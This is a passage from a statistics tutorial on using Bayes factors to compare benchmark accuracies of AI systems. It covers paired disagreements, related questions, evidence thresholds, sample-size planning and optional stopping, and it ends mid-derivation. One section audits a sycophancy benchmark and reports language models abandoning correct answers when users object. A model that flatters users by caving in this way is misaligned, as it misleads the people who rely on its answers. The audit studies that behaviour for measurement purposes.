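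Like the significance test they criticise, a Bayes factor for exact equality will eventually detect any true gap other than zero if the test is long enough. Suppose two systems with accuracies near 71% differ by 0.1 percentage points. With uniform priors, observing that gap on 2,376 questions would give a BF01 of about 30 in favour of equality, while observing it on ten million questions would give a BF10 of about 95 in favour of a difference.

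One reply is that the systems may not be different in the relevant sense. Developers often make changes that they expect to have no effect, such as moving a model to new server software. If the model picks its answers partly at random, its score will vary between runs, but its true accuracy will stay exactly the same if the change leaves the probability of every answer the same. Exact equality is then a real possibility, and a Bayes factor can support it. However, a change in numerical precision may alter a few answers and make the accuracies unequal. The reply also doesn't apply to BERT and Reading Strategies, which are different models with different training.

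Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, accept the premise but dispute the conclusion. When researchers test whether vitamin C has no effect on the common cold, they surely mean an effect too small to notice, not one of exactly zero, and the exact hypothesis is a convenient approximation. Even "this person has no ESP" is hard to test as an exact hypothesis, because small biases in the experiment would shift the results slightly. On this view, the prior probability that someone assigns to zero is the probability of a narrow range around it, and such a range can reasonably be given substantial weight.

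Berger and Delampady also argue against replacing the test with a check of whether zero lies inside a 95% interval, because a value can fall outside the interval without the data counting strongly against it. For BERT and Reading Strategies, for example, 95% of the posterior lies between about 0.9 and 6.1 points, which excludes zero, yet BF10 for a difference is only 1.19. But this argument assumes that zero deserves special treatment, as it does for a change meant to have no effect. For two systems that different teams built in different ways, a gap of zero is no more natural than a gap of 0.3 points, and the hypothesis of exact equality is useful only as an approximation to "nearly equal".

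### When a point can stand in for a range

The approximation works if the range is narrow enough, compared with the standard error, that the data are about equally probable for every gap in it. Averaging over the range then gives almost the same result as using zero alone. Berger and Delampady calculate how far the range can extend on either side of zero before the Bayes factor may be off by more than about 10%. The limit is 0.47 standard errors when the two-sided p-value is 0.05, and 0.33 when it is 0.01. The limit shrinks as zero moves further into the tail, where the likelihood is steeper. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a total width of at most half a standard error.

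With a standard error of 1.32 points, the rule allows a range of about a third of a point on either side of zero. The interval BF01 for that range is 0.90, compared with 0.84 for exact equality, so the approximation holds. A one-point margin is too wide, because the observed results are 5.7 times as probable if BERT's true lead is one point as they are if it is zero. BF01 for that margin rises to 1.38. In this example, 0.84 and 1.38 both mean "almost no evidence", so the error matters little.

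Longer tests make the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the margin stays the same. Casella and Berger (1987; a different Berger), in a comment on Berger and Delampady's paper, stress that the margin cannot depend on the sample size. Collecting more questions does not make a negligible gap matter. At accuracies like those of BERT and Reading Strategies, Berger and Delampady's rule allows a one-point margin only for tests of up to about 260 questions, and a 0.1-point margin only up to about 26,000.

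The two hypotheses can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two systems score 71.3% and 70.7% on a test with 237,600 questions, 100 times as many as ARC-Easy. The Bayes factor against exact equality is about 107, while the Bayes factor in favour of a gap under one point is about 41,000. Both results are correct, because the systems almost certainly differ, and almost certainly by less than a point.

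*Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) describes another difficulty with large samples. At the same threshold of evidence, the data can support a gap of exactly zero but count against a gap arbitrarily close to zero. The paper attributes this to testing a single point and recommends choosing a small range around zero in advance.

An analyst who replaces the point with a range must still define the other hypothesis. In the interval comparisons above, the alternative excluded every gap within the margin. Some analysts instead describe "nearly equal" with a narrow bell curve around zero and leave the alternative unchanged, so both hypotheses allow small gaps. This limits how strong the evidence can become. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its height at zero is about 80, compared with 1 for the triangular prior. BF01 therefore cannot exceed about 80,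 even if the systems are exactly equal and the test has billions of questions. By contrast, when the two hypotheses cover ranges that do not overlap and the true gap lies clearly inside one of them, the evidence for that range grows without limit as the test gets longer.

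## When both systems answer the same questions

The Bayes factors calculated so far treat the two sets of answers as independent, although BERT and Reading Strategies answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for almost any system and others defeat almost any system, so errors tend to coincide. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two scores A and B as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

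where r is the correlation between the systems' scores on individual questions. The earlier figure of 1.32 points assumed that r is zero. If r is positive, the standard error is smaller and the same 3.5-point lead is stronger evidence of a difference. Wang recommends comparing systems question by question as a general default, since it gains precision without any further testing.

### Only the disagreements count

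A paired analysis sorts the questions by which systems got them right. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues report only how many questions BERT and Reading Strategies each got right, so the table below uses an invented split that matches those totals, with 1,000 questions that only one system got right.

| | Reading Strategies right | Reading Strategies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BERT right | 1,179 | 542 |
| BERT wrong | 458 | 197 |

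The 1,179 questions that both systems got right and the 197 that both got wrong don't affect the difference between their totals. BERT's lead of 84 is the 542 questions that only BERT got right minus the 458 that only the other system got right. The disagreement rate, the share of questions that exactly one system answers correctly, is 1,000 / 2,376, or 42%.

Consonni and La Rocca (2018), in *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions*, show how this simplifies the Bayes factor. They describe the four cells with three probabilities: the probability η that the systems disagree, the probability that both are wrong when they agree, and the probability φ that the first system is right when they disagree. The gap in true accuracy is η(2φ − 1), so as long as the systems sometimes disagree, their accuracies are equal exactly when φ is one half. If the priors on the other two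 probabilities are the same under both hypotheses and independent of φ, their contributions to the marginal likelihoods cancel in the Bayes factor.

What remains is a coin-tossing problem. Let b be the number of questions that only the first system got right, c the number that only the second got right, and m = b + c. Under H0 each disagreement is a toss of a fair coin:

P(b | H0) = C(m, b) × 2⁻ᵐ

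Under H1, φ needs a prior. A convenient choice is the Beta(a, a) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. It is uniform when a = 1 and becomes more concentrated as a grows. Averaging over it gives

P(b | H1) = C(m, b) × B(b + a, c + a) / B(a, a)

where B(x, y) is the beta function, the integral of tˣ⁻¹(1 − t)ʸ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the paired Bayes factor:

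BF01 = 2⁻ᵐ × B(a, a) / B(b + a, c + a)

With a = 1, all m + 1 possible values of b are equally probable under H1, and BF10 is 2ᵐ / [(m + 1) × C(m, b)].

### The same two scores, very different Bayes factors

If BERT and Reading Strategies made errors independently, the two systems would disagree on about 987 questions. Correlated errors would mean fewer disagreements, but the lead would still be 84 questions.

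| Disagreements | Only BERT right | Only Reading Strategies right | Standard error, in points | BF10 with a = 1 | BF10 with a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 542 | 458 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 7.5 |
| 750 | 417 | 333 | 1.15 | 5.1 | 22 |
| 500 | 292 | 208 | 0.94 | 66 | 150 |

With 1,000 disagreements and a uniform prior, the data hardly favour either hypothesis. With 500, they favour a difference by 66 to 1, because a lead of 84 is less likely to arise by chance in 500 coin tosses than in 1,000.

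Two published accuracies are not enough to calculate the paired Bayes factor, because they don't show how often the systems disagreed. The two totals here are consistent with anywhere from 84 to 1,394 disagreements. With 1,394, BF01 is 2.4, which slightly favours equality. With 84, BF10 is about 2 × 10²³, which very strongly favours a difference.

When the two systems disagree as often as independence implies, the paired BF10 is 1.43, compared with 1.19 from the unpaired formula. The difference comes from the priors. Separate uniform priors on the two accuracies give a prior density of 1 at an accuracy gap of zero, whereas a uniform prior on φ with a disagreement rate of 42% gives a density of 1.2. By the Savage–Dickey ratio, this raises BF10 by a factor of 1.2.

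The Bayes factor still depends on the prior when the answers are paired, as the last column of the table shows. With a = 50, the prior on φ has a standard deviation of about five percentage points around one half. This prior makes small imbalances more plausible and raises BF10 for the 1,000-disagreement case from 1.35 to 7.5.

The prior width τ, the standard deviation of the prior on the accuracy gap, depends on both a and the disagreement rate. With a = 50, τ is about 4.2 points if the systems disagree on 42% of questions but only 2.1 points if they disagree on 21%. Anyone who specifies τ directly has to take the disagreement rate into account, and then the number of agreements affects the Bayes factor after all. Consonni and La Rocca mention a long-running dispute among statisticians about whether agreements should affect it.

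### A prior built from imaginary disagreements

Consonni and La Rocca consider the uniform prior unsatisfactory for this test because a researcher who takes H0 seriously enough to test it should expect any difference to be fairly small. Their alternative, an "intrinsic" prior, starts from a chosen number of imaginary disagreements, each settled by a fair coin. For every possible split, they update the uniform prior as if the split were real data, then average the results, weighting each by the split's probability under the fair coin. More imaginary disagreements pull the prior closer to one half.

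They try it on three invented surveys that ask people before and after a speech whether they support a president. People who change their minds correspond to questions on which two systems disagree. In the first survey of 100 people, 17 switched to supporting the president and 10 switched away. The p-value is 0.25, and with even prior odds and a uniform prior, the posterior probability of no net change is 0.64. That probability falls to 0.47 as the number of imaginary switches grows from 0 to 27, the number of switches in the survey. In the second survey, the switches were 21 and 9, and the probability stays between about 0.24 and 0.29 throughout.

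Moving the prior towards H0 can raise the probability of H0 instead of lowering it. In the third survey, which had only 14 people, seven switched one way and one switched the other. The probability of no change rises from 0.22 to 0.26 because the seven-to-one split fits values of φ far from one half, and the intrinsic prior gives those values less weight.

The analyst still has to choose the number of imaginary disagreements. For BERT and Reading Strategies, about 200 give a prior roughly as wide as Beta(50, 50), which leads to a BF10 of about 7.5 in the 1,000-disagreement case. Consonni and La Rocca recommend plotting the result over a range of numbers instead of justifying a single number.

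### How correlated are the errors of real systems?

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open language models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.57 points to 1.28, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly one third between two models' errors. If the errors of BERT and Reading Strategies were equally correlated, the two systems would disagree on about 660 questions, and BF10 with a uniform prior would be about 10. This is only a guess, since the models and the test are different.

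For other pairs of systems, using the same questions brings no gain. Williams gives the full joint counts for a graph neural network and a large language model that had to tell a naturally occurring mixed-language sentence from a copy in which the switch between languages had been moved. Over 11 language pairs and 7,920 items, the systems disagreed 2,964 times, compared with about 2,961 expected from independent errors at the same accuracies.

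On the Danish–English items, the network alone was right 198 times and the language model alone 159 times, out of 1,000. The lead of 3.9 points is close to BERT's. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers, gives a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting equality. The paired Bayes factor is 1.8 in favour of equality with a uniform prior, and 2.5 in favour of a difference with a = 50. None of these results is strong evidence. On the Turkish–English items, the language model alone was right 64 times and the network alone 30 times, and the Bayes factor with a uniform prior is about 65 in favour of a difference.

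A Bayes factor can also test whether the two systems' errors are correlated. *Are two Classifiers performing equally?* (Barber, 2004) proposed a Bayesian treatment that allows for dependent errors, and *Bayesian Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Barber, 2013) works through examples. One hypothesis treats the classifiers as independent, each with its own probabilities for the possible outcomes. The other gives a separate probability to every combination of the two classifiers' outcomes. In one example with 1,000 items and three possible outcomes, the Bayes factor is 3,020 to 1 in favour of independence, and in another it is about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of dependence.

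This test can show whether pairing is likely to matter, but not whether the two systems perform equally well. In the example that favours independence, one classifier's outcomes split 511, 32 and 457 and the other's 198, 344 and 458, so they plainly behave differently. With uniform priors, the test favours independence by about 12 to 1 for the Danish–English counts.

Barber's textbook goes back to treating the answers as independent when it tests which classifier is better. If one classifier gets 35 of 55 items right and the other gets 28, it gives a Bayes factor of 0.516 for "the first is better" over "they are the same". With 350 and 280 right out of 550, the factor is 676. Both figures are half what they should be, because the calculation restricts the prior to cases where the first classifier is better but does not rescale it, leaving it with a total probability of only one half. The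 corrected factors are 1.03 and about 1,350.

### Related questions, repeated answers and overlapping training sets

The paired formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the population. Many tests break this assumption by including several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into several languages. A system that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, and counting each answer as an independent observation overstates the evidence.

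Miller found that allowing for related questions in results from Anthropic's models multiplied the standard error of a score by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. The multiplier was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 3.05 on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage.

As a rough correction to the Bayes factor, divide b and c by the square of this multiplier. Suppose BERT and Reading Strategies disagreed on 500 questions, so that BF10 with a uniform prior was 66. A multiplier of 1.10 would reduce it to about 21, and one of 1.88 would reduce it to 0.77, slightly in favour of equality. (Miller's multipliers are for single scores. The multiplier for a difference may be smaller, because a hard passage can lower both scores equally.)

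Repeated answers to the same question cause a more extreme version of the problem. Suppose each system answers every question ten times and never changes its answer to a given question. The 1,000 disagreements become 10,000, the lead grows tenfold to 840, and the formula returns a BF10 of about 27 trillion instead of 1.35, although the repeats add no information.

When answers do vary, repeating each question makes the score more precise, up to a limit. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and treating that average as one observation. In an example where questions are evenly spread from impossible to certain, asking twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A question's average score can fall between right and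 wrong, so the formula with b and c no longer applies. On a large test, a normal approximation using the standard error of the paired differences can replace it.

Cross-validation raises the same issue for researchers comparing training methods instead of finished systems. They divide a data set into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Any two of the training sets overlap heavily (when k is more than two), so the results are correlated. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, use a common approximation that sets this correlation, ρ, to 1/k. The standard error of the average difference over n results with standard deviation s is then

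s × √(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ))

Ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation produce 100 results, but by this formula they carry only about as much information as eight independent results. Adding more runs cannot raise that equivalent number above nine.

### How a hierarchical model corrects the count

A hierarchical model gives each group of related questions its own parameter and treats those parameters as draws from a shared distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use one for reading tests. In their model, a system has an overall accuracy θ, and its accuracy on each passage comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, where d controls how much accuracy varies between passages. If d is large, the system's accuracy on every passage is close to θ and the questions are nearly independent. If d is close to zero, the system gets almost everything right on some passages and almost everything wrong on others,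 so each passage counts as little more than one observation.

Under this model, two answers about the same passage have a correlation of 1/(d + 1). With g questions per passage, the variance of the overall score is 1 + (g − 1)/(d + 1) times what it would be if the answers were independent.

The same structure works for disagreements. Each passage gets its own value of φ, and H0 sets the average of these values to one half. Suppose the 500 disagreements between BERT and Reading Strategies came from 50 passages with ten each, and d were 9. The variance would be 1.9 times as large, the 500 disagreements would provide as much information as about 263 independent ones, and BF10 would fall from 66 to about 3. In practice d is unknown, so it gets its own prior, and both marginal likelihoods average over its possible values. The variation between passages provides information about d. The result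 has no exact formula, so calculating it requires a method such as bridge sampling.

Williams applies a hierarchical model to the 11 language pairs. Across all pairs, the language model wins 1,536 of the 2,964 disagreements, or 51.8%. If its true share were the same in every language pair, the probability that this share exceeds 55% would be about 1 in 4,000. The hierarchical model lets the share vary between pairs. Under it, the share on a *new* language pair has a 21% probability of exceeding 55% and a 5% probability of being below 45%, in which case the network would be clearly ahead.

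Sharing information between groups also improves the estimate for each one. When Corani and colleagues simulated comparisons of two classifiers on 50 data sets, pulling each estimated difference towards the overall average reduced the mean squared error from 0.00036 to 0.00012. But the shared distribution is another prior to choose. In one of their comparisons on real data, changing the prior on that distribution's shape raised the probability that one classifier was more than a point better than the other from 0.87 to 0.95.

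It is also easy to omit the per-question effects that account for pairing in a statistical model. Mandujano Reyes first modeled the MMLU-Pro results with a separate effect for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of a difference between systems was 1.57 points, as if they had answered different questions. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a simple paired analysis.

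## Why a Bayes factor can stay undecided

BERT's lead of 84 questions can give a BF10 of 1.35, 66 or 150, depending on the prior and on how often the two systems disagreed. To reach a verdict, researchers usually pick a threshold k, often 3 or 10. If BF10 is at least k, the verdict is that the systems differ. If BF01 is at least k (so BF10 is at most 1/k), the verdict is that they are equal. Anything in between is undecided. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, note that researchers typically read a value between 1/3 and 3 as an absence of evidence for either hypothesis and a reason to collect more data.

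With a uniform prior and 1,000 disagreements, the comparison is undecided on BERT's lead at thresholds of both 3 and 10. With 750 disagreements, BF10 is 5.1, which is enough to conclude that the systems differ at a threshold of 3 but not at 10. For someone who starts with even odds, a Bayes factor of 3 gives the favored hypothesis a posterior probability of 75%, and a factor of 10 gives it 91%. Someone who uses the lower threshold to conclude that the systems are equal can therefore still have a 25% chance of being wrong.

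Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that two quantities are equal. Kass and Raftery's 1995 article *Bayes factors* describes biologists who suspected that a strain of *E. coli* acquired a certain mutation through faulty DNA repair. If they were right, the mutation would be equally common in cells selected for a second, rare trait and in unselected cells. The two proportions came out nearly equal, but a significance test could not measure how strongly this supported the biologists' hypothesis.

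### Where the thresholds come from

Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor in the 1930s, proposed a verbal scale whose boundaries are half a unit apart in base-10 logarithm, so one of them is 3.2. Kass and Raftery merge two of his categories and also offer their own scale. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* lists a later version with different labels.

| Scale | Categories |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys, as merged by Kass and Raftery | 1–3.2 "not worth more than a bare mention"; 3.2–10 substantial; 10–100 strong; over 100 decisive |
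| Kass and Raftery | 1–3 "not worth more than a bare mention"; 3–20 positive; 20–150 strong; over 150 very strong |
| Later relabelling | 1–3 anecdotal; 3–10 moderate; 10–30 strong; 30–100 very strong; over 100 extreme |

The labels for Bayes factors are conventions, and a value of 15 is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. Kass and Raftery call the categories a rough description of scientific standards of evidence and say the right standard depends on the context. For example, they cite an argument that forensic evidence should reach odds of 1,000, not 100, before it can settle a criminal trial on its own. Baskurt and Evans (2013), in *Hypothesis Assessment and Inequalities for Bayes Factors and Relative Belief Ratios*, doubt that anyone could determine a universal scale.

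Schad and colleagues object that a threshold such as 10 is only a rule of thumb, because a principled decision also depends on the value of each outcome. Suppose a developer would save some money by switching to a cheaper model if it is equally good, but would lose 20 times as much if it is not. Switching pays off on average only if the posterior odds of equality exceed 20. With even prior odds, this requires a BF01 above 20, regardless of how a scale labels that strength of evidence.

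### Support for equality grows slowly

On each question, the difference between two systems' scores is 1, 0 or −1. The variance of this difference, v, is about the same as the disagreement rate when the gap is small. With n questions, the observed gap varies around the true gap with variance v/n. Under H1, the true gap has a normal prior centred on zero with width τ. The observed gap therefore has variance v/n under H0 and v/n + τ² under H1.

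The height of a normal curve at its centre is 1/√(2π × variance). If the observed gap is exactly zero, the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two heights:

BF01 = √((v/n + τ²) / (v/n)) = √(1 + nτ²/v)

For any other observed gap, Pawel and Held's formula multiplies this square root by exp(−½z² × nτ²/(v + nτ²)), where z is the gap divided by its standard error. That multiplier is never above 1, so the square root is the most support for equality that a test of n questions can provide.

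Suppose two systems disagree on one question in five (v = 0.2) and τ is five percentage points. Even if their scores are identical, BF01 does not reach 3 until the test has 640 questions, 10 until it has 7,920, or 100 until it has about 800,000. On a test the size of ARC-Easy, BF01 cannot exceed 5.5 for these systems, so we could never conclude that they are equal at a threshold of 10.

Support for a real difference grows much faster. If the true gap is δ, the average of z² is 1 + nδ²/v, which is proportional to n on a long test. Since z² sits in an exponent, BF10 grows exponentially. Its average logarithm is

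½(1 + nδ²/v) × nτ²/(v + nτ²) − ½ ln(1 + nτ²/v)

The "typical" values below are the exponentials of this average.

| Questions | BF01 if the observed gap is zero | Typical BF10, true gap 1 point | Typical BF10, true gap 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 2,376 | 5.5 | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| 3,840 | 7.0 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 7,920 | 10 | 1.2 | 420 |

With a true gap of two points, the typical Bayes factor is close to 1 at 1,000 questions, reaches 10 at about 3,840 and is in the hundreds by 7,920. If the true gap is only one point, the typical Bayes factor wrongly favours equality until the test has about 7,100 questions.

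The same imbalance occurs more generally. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) cites a 2010 result by Johnson and Rossell for priors that are continuous and positive at zero. BF10 shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n if H0 is true, whereas BF01 typically shrinks exponentially in n if H1 is true. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013) adds that the imbalance is already "quite dramatic" at moderate sample sizes. It arises because H1 includes gaps very close to zero, and results from two equal systems can hardly rule out a gap of a tenth of a point, even though they can quickly rule out a gap of ten points.

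One remedy is a "nonlocal" prior, which has a density of zero at a gap of zero. For example, we can multiply the normal curve by the square of the gap and rescale it so that its standard deviation is still five points. With identical scores, BF01 then reaches 10 at about 870 questions instead of 7,920. However, this prior makes a strong assumption about small gaps, because it makes a gap of half a point about 25 times less plausible than one of four points. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* recommends combining nonlocal priors with the intrinsic priors described earlier, but acknowledges that some statisticians disapprove of nonlocal priors.

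### Planning for an undecided result

A researcher can estimate the chance of each verdict before paying for a test. For the example with v = 0.2, a simulation goes as follows:

1. Choose the number of questions, the prior, the threshold and a true gap, say two points.
2. For each question, let the systems disagree with a probability of 0.2. When they disagree, let the better system be the one that is right with a probability of 0.55, which produces a gap of 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.02.
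3. Compute the Bayes factor from the simulated results and record the verdict.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count the verdicts, then try other gaps and other test lengths.

Pawel and Held derive a formula that replaces the simulation when the normal approximation is good enough, and implement it in the R package bfpwr. We used the same approximation for the next table, with τ = 5 points and a threshold of 3. Each cell gives the rounded percentage chances of "equal", "undecided" and "different", in that order.

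| Questions | True gap 0 | True gap 1 point | True gap 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 88 / 12 |
| 1,000 | 49 / 49 / 2 | 40 / 54 / 6 | 21 / 60 / 19 |
| 2,376 | 74 / 24 / 2 | 50 / 41 / 9 | 15 / 45 / 41 |
| 5,000 | 84 / 15 / 1 | 43 / 40 / 17 | 4 / 23 / 73 |
| 10,000 | 90 / 10 / 1 | 27 / 39 / 33 | 0 / 3 / 96 |

With 500 questions, the Bayes factor is almost certain to be undecided. With 1,000 questions and a true gap of two points, a verdict of "equal" is slightly more likely than "different". A true gap of one point is hard to detect at all of these benchmark sizes, and on a benchmark the size of ARC-Easy the verdict is "equal" half the time. Longer benchmarks narrow the range of observed gaps that count as undecided, but even at 10,000 questions that range runs from about 0.7 to 1.2 points.

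Like p-values, Bayes factors also vary greatly from one test to the next, as Schad and colleagues stress. If the true gap is two points and many researchers each draw their own 2,376 questions, the middle 80% will get a BF10 between 0.27 and 59. Without anyone having made a mistake, some would report moderate evidence for equality and others strong evidence for a difference.

Raising the threshold increases the number of questions needed much more when the systems are equal than when they differ. To have an 80% chance of the right verdict at a threshold of 3, a researcher needs about 3,500 questions if the systems are equal and about 5,800 if the gap is two points. At a threshold of 10, the researcher needs about 41,000 if they are equal and about 7,500 if the gap is two points.

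Researchers rarely know the true gap in advance. Pawel and Held therefore separate the analysis prior, which is used to compute the Bayes factor, from a design prior, which describes what the researcher expects when planning the test. If we draw the true gap from the analysis prior, a test of 2,376 questions returns "different" 66% of the time, "equal" 16% and "undecided" 18%. Most of the "equal" verdicts come from draws in which the gap is small.

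A clinical trial of the drug mirtazapine for agitation in people with dementia illustrates how uncertainty about the true effect changes the sample size needed. Suppose H1 is that the drug lowers an agitation score by exactly six points. If that is the true effect, the trial would need 124 patients per group for an 80% chance of a Bayes factor of 10. If the planners instead expected an effect of about six points, with a standard deviation of two, it would need 195 per group. With 124 per group, the trial would also have an 80% chance of reaching 10 in favour of no effect if there is none, because each hypothesis is a single value and neither includes values close to the other. The actual trial, planned around a significance test, ended with a p-value of 0.53 and a Bayes factor in favour of no effect (BF01) of 2.7, just short of 3.

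Baskurt and Evans recommend the simpler check of calculating how often the Bayes factor will fall on the wrong side of 1. In one of their examples, with 50 measurements and a prior as wide as the spread of a single measurement, the Bayes factor points against H0 in only 5% of experiments when H0 is true. When the true mean is 0.3 standard deviations from zero, it points against H0 in 55% of experiments and wrongly favours H0 in the other 45%.

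### Three Bayes factors from a sycophancy audit

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes factors to argue that certain changes to a prompt have no effect. The paper audits SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, which is a language model's tendency to abandon its answer because a user objects. SycEval uses scripted objections and counts how often the model gives way. The audit compares two versions of a script on the same items, so the two versions take the place of the two systems.

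Naming a specific alternative answer in a mild objection made the model Llama-3.1-8B follow the user almost 50 percentage points more often. SycEval's two stronger objections, which add a made-up justification or citation, already name an answer, so naming it again should change little. A third comparison moved an instruction to answer concisely from the objection to the original question and tested a different model, Qwen3-4B.

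| Change to the script | Items | Observed effect, in points | Equivalence bound, in points | BF01 | Reported reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an answer, with justification | 39 | +5.9 | ±11.4 | 2.64 | "inconclusive" |
| Naming an answer, with citation | 28 | +4.3 | ±9.0 | 3.95 | "favors null" |
| Moving the instruction | 196 | +0.7 | ±4.5 | 11.89 | "confirmed null" |

The equivalence bound is the margin used in a separate significance test of whether the effect is small enough to ignore. Gupta and colleagues are right never to treat a p-value above 0.05 as sufficient evidence of no effect. But their first two results are similar despite having different labels. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of no effect is 73% in the first case and 80% in the second. The labels differ because the threshold is 3 and the Bayes factors are 2.64 and 3.95. The second result, which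 crossed the threshold, had fewer items.

The second result does not rule out an effect of several points. An equivalence test with a bound of ±9 points could at best show that the effect is smaller than nine points, and the observed effect was 4.3. Elsewhere in the audit, moving the instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving way by 5.1 points, which Gupta and colleagues count as a real effect. An effect of that size from naming an answer would fall within the bound. The data from the 28 items favour zero over whatever range of effects H1 allowed, which is a weaker claim than that naming an answer has no effect.

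The statistical appendix does not state that range, because it gives no prior for the Bayes factors. We can guess the prior from the third result. The reported equivalence test has a p-value of 0.0415, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. The default prior in many statistical packages is a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) with a scale of 0.707 standard deviations. With that standard error, this prior gives a BF01 of about 11.9, so Gupta and colleagues may well have used it.

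If they did, half of H1's probability was on effects larger than about 22 points in either direction. The 28 items could not then have produced a BF01 above about 5, whatever the model answered. The third result would also depend heavily on the default. With a normal prior of width five points, the same 196 items give a BF01 of about 2.4, which is undecided.

### Adding questions until a verdict appears

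The natural response to an undecided result is to add more questions and check again, which statisticians call optional stopping. This invalidates an ordinary significance test, because someone who checks the p-value after every question will almost surely see it fall below 0.05 eventually, even if the two systems are equal.

If H0 is true, the probability that BF10 *ever* reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the researcher looks. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) give a short proof in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*. Under any stopping rule, the average BF10 when H0 is true is the sum, over every possible result D, of P(D | H0) × P(D | H1) / P(D | H0). Each term equals P(D | H1), and these probabilities add up to 1, so the average is 1. BF10 can't be negative, so if it reached 10 in more than a tenth of cases, its average would exceed 1.

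The limit is 10% for a threshold of 10 and 33% for a threshold of 3, so the lower threshold offers little protection to someone who keeps checking the Bayes factor. Checking only once is much safer, as equal systems were judged "different" in at most 3% of tests in the table above.

The guarantee requires H0 to specify the probability of every result exactly. The paired Bayes factor meets this condition because under H0 each disagreement is a fair coin toss. The unpaired version does not, because the systems' shared accuracy is unknown, so the limit holds only on average over the prior on that accuracy. Hendriksen and colleagues prove stronger results for some special models, including a common test of whether a mean is zero.

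The researcher must also fix the prior in advance, and it must not depend on the sampling plan. Hendriksen and colleagues warn that some popular default priors do depend on it, including the Gunel–Dickey priors for two-by-two tables, a natural format for two systems' right and wrong answers. The questions also need to arrive in random order, since a benchmark sorted by subject could give one system an early lead. The limit doesn't protect readers from someone who runs five benchmarks and reports only the highest Bayes factor.

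Some statisticians argue that the stopping rule does not matter. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that stopping at a convenient moment makes some results more likely, but by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor stays the same. It concludes that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the researcher reports a Bayes factor. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported this view with a simulation in 2014. He generated half the experiments from H0 and half from H1, drawing a new effect from the prior for each H1 experiment, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, say 3.5 to 1 for one hypothesis, that hypothesis had generated about 3.5 times as many as the other.

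de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulation with one change. They kept the effect under H1 at a fixed, plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior. With a fixed number of observations, the reported odds were then slightly wrong. With optional stopping they were badly wrong, and experiments that stopped early overstated the odds on average.

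The dispute is about whether the prior describes effects that really occur. De Heide and Grünwald point out that few researchers believe their default priors literally. In their example, a standard Cauchy prior gives a new fertiliser a more than one-in-twenty chance of adding six metres to the average height of corn. Rouder's check is reassuring only if such effects occur as often as the prior implies. De Heide and Grünwald accept that researchers whose priors match their beliefs can stop collecting data at any time.

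This objection applies mainly to verdicts of equality. The 1/k limit on false claims of a difference holds whatever prior H1 puts on the gap. The matching limit on false claims of equality holds only on average over that prior, so the error rate can exceed it when the true gap is small. In the table above, a test of 2,376 questions returns "equal" 74% of the time when the systems are equal and 50% of the time when the true gap is one point. That verdict requires a Bayes factor of at least 3, but it is only about 1.5 times as likely under equality as under a one-point gap. Someone who keeps adding questions has more chances to stop at the wrong answer.

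A safer approach is to fix a few looks in advance, for example after every 1,000 questions. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) shows how to calculate the chance of each verdict under such a plan without simulation, by adding up the chances of reaching it at each look. Before running either system, a team can use the same calculation to find the average number of questions needed and how much that number is likely to vary.

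## How the width of the prior changes the verdict

The planning tables above assumed a prior width τ of five percentage points. For the actual scores of BERT and Reading Strategies, that width gives a BF10 of 7.3, which is enough to conclude that the systems differ at a threshold of 3. A width of 50 points gives 0.95, which very slightly favours equality. The test results are the same in both cases, and the estimated gap changes by only a quarter of a point.

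### The Bayes factor at any width

To isolate the effect of the prior, we again treat the two sets of answers as independent. The observed gap d is 3.5 points, its standard error s is 1.32 points, and z = d/s = 2.68.

As in the planning calculations, the observed gap has variance s² under H0 and s² + τ² under H1, and BF10 is the ratio of the heights of the two normal curves at d. With r = τ²/s², this ratio is

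BF10 = (1 + r)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)]

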